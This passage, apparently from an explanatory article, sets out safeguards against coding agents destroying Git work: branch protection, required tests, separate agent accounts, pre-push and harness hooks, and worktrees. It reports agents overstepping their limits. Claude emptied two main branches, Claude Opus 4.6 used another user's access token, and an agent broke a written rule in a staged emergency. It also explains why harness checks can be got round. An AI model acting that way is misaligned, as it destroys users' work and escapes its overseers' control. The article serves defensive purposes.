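Several of these measures are server rules, which cannot protect uncommitted local edits. When the agent in the example project runs `git reset --hard`, it sends nothing to the server, so no server rule can save the unstaged edit to `report.py`. Protecting that edit requires a commit, a snapshot or a separate folder for the agent.

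### Rules on the server

The server refuses certain changes to a protected branch. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a protection rule by default blocks force pushes to the branches it covers and prevents anyone from deleting them. With such a rule on `main`, a forced push of D fails, B and C stay where they are, and the agent has to merge or rebase.

Teams that run their own Git server can use two settings. `receive.denyNonFastForwards` blocks any push, even a forced one, that would drop commits from a branch, and `receive.denyDeletes` blocks the deletion of branches and tags. Git's handbook recommends the second setting because, without it, users could delete `main` and push a history without those commits as a new `main`, with the same result as a force push.

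The two settings apply to every branch and every user, so after rebasing the personal branch `timeout`, the user can't replace D with D′ and has to push under a new name. The old branches pile up because removing one means deleting files on the server by hand. A server-side `update` hook, a script that runs for each branch in a push, can be more selective. It receives the branch's name, old commit and new commit, so it can refuse D on `main` and still let the user rewrite `timeout`.

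GitHub's rules apply to branches by name or pattern, so they can exempt personal branches too. But a force push can still overwrite a colleague's feature branch if no rule covers it. Protecting branches in a private repository also requires a paid plan. Some organisations have made these rules compulsory. The UK Health Security Agency's standard *Branch protection rules* requires every team to block force pushes and deletions on the default branch of every repository, and to accept changes only through pull requests.

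### Pull requests and automatic tests

In the incident described on the Karakun blog, Claude emptied two `main` branches with ordinary pushes, so blocking force pushes would not have helped. Requiring pull requests would have kept those commits off `main`, at least until somebody merged them. GitHub can also require automatic tests to pass before a merge. The Karakun developer believes this would have stopped both the broken build file and the deletions, even if pull requests merged automatically after passing.

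He is probably right, provided the tests build the project. A commit that deletes every file usually deletes the tests too, so nothing reports a success to GitHub and the merge stays blocked. GitHub counts skipped tests as passed, which is a weakness. The owner should also specify which app must report the result, since otherwise anyone with write access can set it.

By default, required tests are "strict", meaning that a branch must contain the latest `main` before it can merge. In the example, the agent has to bring in B and C first, so the tests run on the combined code. This rule leads to more test runs, because each merge makes every other open pull request out of date. If ten agents each have an open pull request and update it after every merge, the updates add 45 runs. A merge queue makes these updates unnecessary by testing each pull request together with those ahead of it.

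Tests can miss a merge that discards the colleague's change to `retries`, but the pull request compares the agent's merged branch with the latest `main`, so it shows the line changing from 5 to 3. Somebody still has to read it, and people may come to approve pull requests as automatically as they approve commands, but a reviewer can at least see the result of the agent's work.

### A separate account for the agent

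A server identifies whoever pushes by their credentials, so an agent that uses a developer's credentials has the developer's permissions, including any exemption from branch protection. On GitHub, admins are exempt by default, and the owner of a personal repository has admin permissions. If a developer protects `main` but leaves the default exemption in place, the rule may not apply to their own agent.

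The owner can end the exemption, but then can no longer push small changes directly. The Karakun developer faced this choice on his personal projects and recommends a separate account for anything serious. If the agent's account has write access but no admin permissions, the rule applies to the agent, and the owner can still push under the default exemption.

Reviews also work better when the agent has its own account. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so a developer working alone can approve the agent's pull requests only if the agent opens them from a separate account.

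A GitHub App can give an agent its own identity without a second user account. According to GitHub's *Managing deploy keys*, an owner can limit an app's access tokens to particular repositories and permissions, and the tokens don't depend on any user. These limits can't be set per branch, so `main` still needs a protection rule.

Copilot's cloud agent has tighter limits. According to GitHub, it can push to only one branch, can't run `git push` itself, and can't approve or merge a pull request. The person who asked for the work can't approve the pull request either, so if the project requires approval, someone else has to review it. Copilot appears as the author of its commits, and each commit message links to the session's log, so a colleague who finds something missing can trace what happened.

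A separate account takes some setup, and it helps only if the agent can't reach the owner's credentials. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, once used another user's access token. Running the agent in a container or on a cloud machine that holds only the agent's own credentials keeps the owner's out of reach.

### A check before each push

Some developers won't want a second account for every small project. The Karakun developer wanted to keep pushing to `main` himself and stop only his agents, so he wrote a `pre-push` hook, a script that Git runs on the user's computer before each push. Git tells the script which commits the push would replace. For a forced push of D, the script receives this line, shown here with headings:

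```
local branch       its commit    remote branch      its commit
refs/heads/main    d47b913       refs/heads/main    c81e02a
```

Git can run a `pre-push` script before each push, and it aborts the whole push if the script ends with an error. One developer's script blocks agents from pushing to `main`. On other branches, it checks forced pushes with the same test as `--force-if-includes`. The script can recognise agents because Claude Code and Codex set an environment variable in every command they run, and any program started by such a command inherits it.

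Harnesses also have hooks that can block a command before it runs, but these check only the command's text. They can stop `git push --force`, but they could not have stopped the first push in the Karakun incident, because Claude's command only started a test. Git's `pre-push` hook runs during the push itself, whichever program called `git push`.

For uncommitted work, however, a harness rule has the advantage over a Git hook. Git has no hook that runs before `git reset --hard`, `git restore` or `git clean` discards edits. A harness rule can recognise those commands when the agent types them, so it can protect `report.py`.

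The Karakun developer tested his check with the staged emergency in which a written rule alone had failed in 2 of 7 runs. In six new runs, the agent always pushed its fix to a separate branch and waited for approval. He then did the twelve runs with his override, in three variants. In the first, nothing mentioned the override. In the second, the agent's instructions reserved it for him, and the third added the message about his flight. The agent left `main` untouched in all eighteen runs.

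This result is encouraging, but eighteen runs of one scenario on one developer's computer can't rule out occasional failures. A local check is only a convention, which the agent can disregard.

The trials also show that the check can delay urgent work. A fix for a production failure would have had to wait until the developer landed from his supposed flight. Server rules that require a person's approval cause the same delay, but a pull request that merges automatically after passing its tests does not.

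Cloning doesn't copy hooks, so the check has to be installed separately in each new clone. The script that caused the Karakun incident pushed from fresh clones. The `core.hooksPath` setting can instead direct all of a user's repositories to one hooks folder, but Git then ignores the hooks in each project's own folder.

### Separate clones and worktrees

The surest way to protect the user's unfinished edits from a hard reset is to have the agent work in another folder. That folder can be a separate clone or a Git worktree. They differ in what the agent shares with the user:

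| | Worktree | Separate clone |
|---|---|---|
| Files on disk | Own | Own |
| Index and HEAD | Own | Own |
| Commits and leftover objects | Shared | Own |
| Local branches | Shared | Own |
| Stashes | Shared | Own |
| Hooks | Shared | Own |
| Branches on the server | Shared | Shared |

In either kind of folder, the agent can run `git reset --hard` without affecting `report.py` in the user's folder. But in a worktree, it still has access to some of the user's other work. According to Git's manual, worktrees share almost all references (the names that lead to commits), including the stash. If the user stashes the edit to `report.py` and the agent then runs `git stash drop` in its own worktree, Git drops the newest entry, which may be the user's. The agent can also delete a branch that isn't checked out anywhere.

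Git prevents two worktrees from checking out the same branch. OpenAI's *Worktrees*, which describes how the Codex app uses them, explains that two folders moving the same branch could otherwise lose commits.

A clone avoids the risks of sharing a repository, but it takes more disk space and time to set up. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) calls full clones impractical for large repositories and uses a worktree for each agent instead. But each worktree needs its own installed dependencies, and files that Git ignores, such as those containing local passwords, are missing unless someone copies them. The Codex app keeps only the 15 most recent worktrees it manages and saves a snapshot of the work in an older one before deleting it.

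The main danger with worktrees comes during cleanup, as with Gaubert's 29 deleted worktrees. Anthropic says that when an interactive session ends, Claude Code checks the worktree for uncommitted work and asks the user before removing it if there is any. During the session, it blocks file edits and Git commands aimed at the user's main folder. These blocks rely on paths and command text, so, like other harness rules, they don't track which files a program writes.

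Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested whether agents need separate folders or only clear instructions to stay out of one another's way. A manager agent divided the work among two to four others, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scores are percentages on two benchmarks, one for reproducing research papers and one for writing Python libraries:

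| Setup | PaperBench | Commit0-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2 | 53.1 |
| Several agents, one folder, told not to interfere | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| Several agents, one worktree each | 63.3 | 59.1 |

On PaperBench, several agents sharing one folder did worse than a single agent, but with worktrees they did better. The benchmarks measure finished work, not lost edits, so the result supports isolation only indirectly. Agents using worktrees didn't take more steps than agents sharing a folder. However, using several agents cost about twice as much as using one on PaperBench and four times as much on Commit0-Lite.

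Isolation postpones conflicts until someone merges the branches. Suppose two agents work in separate worktrees, and one sets the timeout to 60 while the other sets it to 10. Both can finish and pass their tests, and Git reports the conflict only when the second branch merges. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) considers this an improvement over a shared folder, where conflicts corrupt work silently. Both versions are already committed when the branches merge, so choosing the wrong one is reversible.

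The delay can make a conflict harder to resolve, because each agent may have built hours of work on its own value. *Claim Plane* (2026) adds that an agent's changes may go beyond its task, and that this may become visible only after a lot of computing and testing. Worktrees also don't separate the resources that programs use while running, so two agents that test against the same database can still overwrite each other's data.

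In Geng and Neubig's system, the agent whose commit causes a conflict has to resolve it in its own worktree before the manager retries the merge. Mistakes there can't damage anyone else's unfinished edits, but the agent can still resolve the conflict by discarding the other side's changes.

Developers differ in how much separation they find worthwhile. Of the 14 developers in *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 divided the work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. One used a single branch at a time because working with several became confusing, and another accepted overlaps and resolved the conflicts later. Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents* advises running tasks in parallel only if they touch different files, and running tasks that share files one after another in a single session. That takes longer, but the second task then starts from the finished result of the first.
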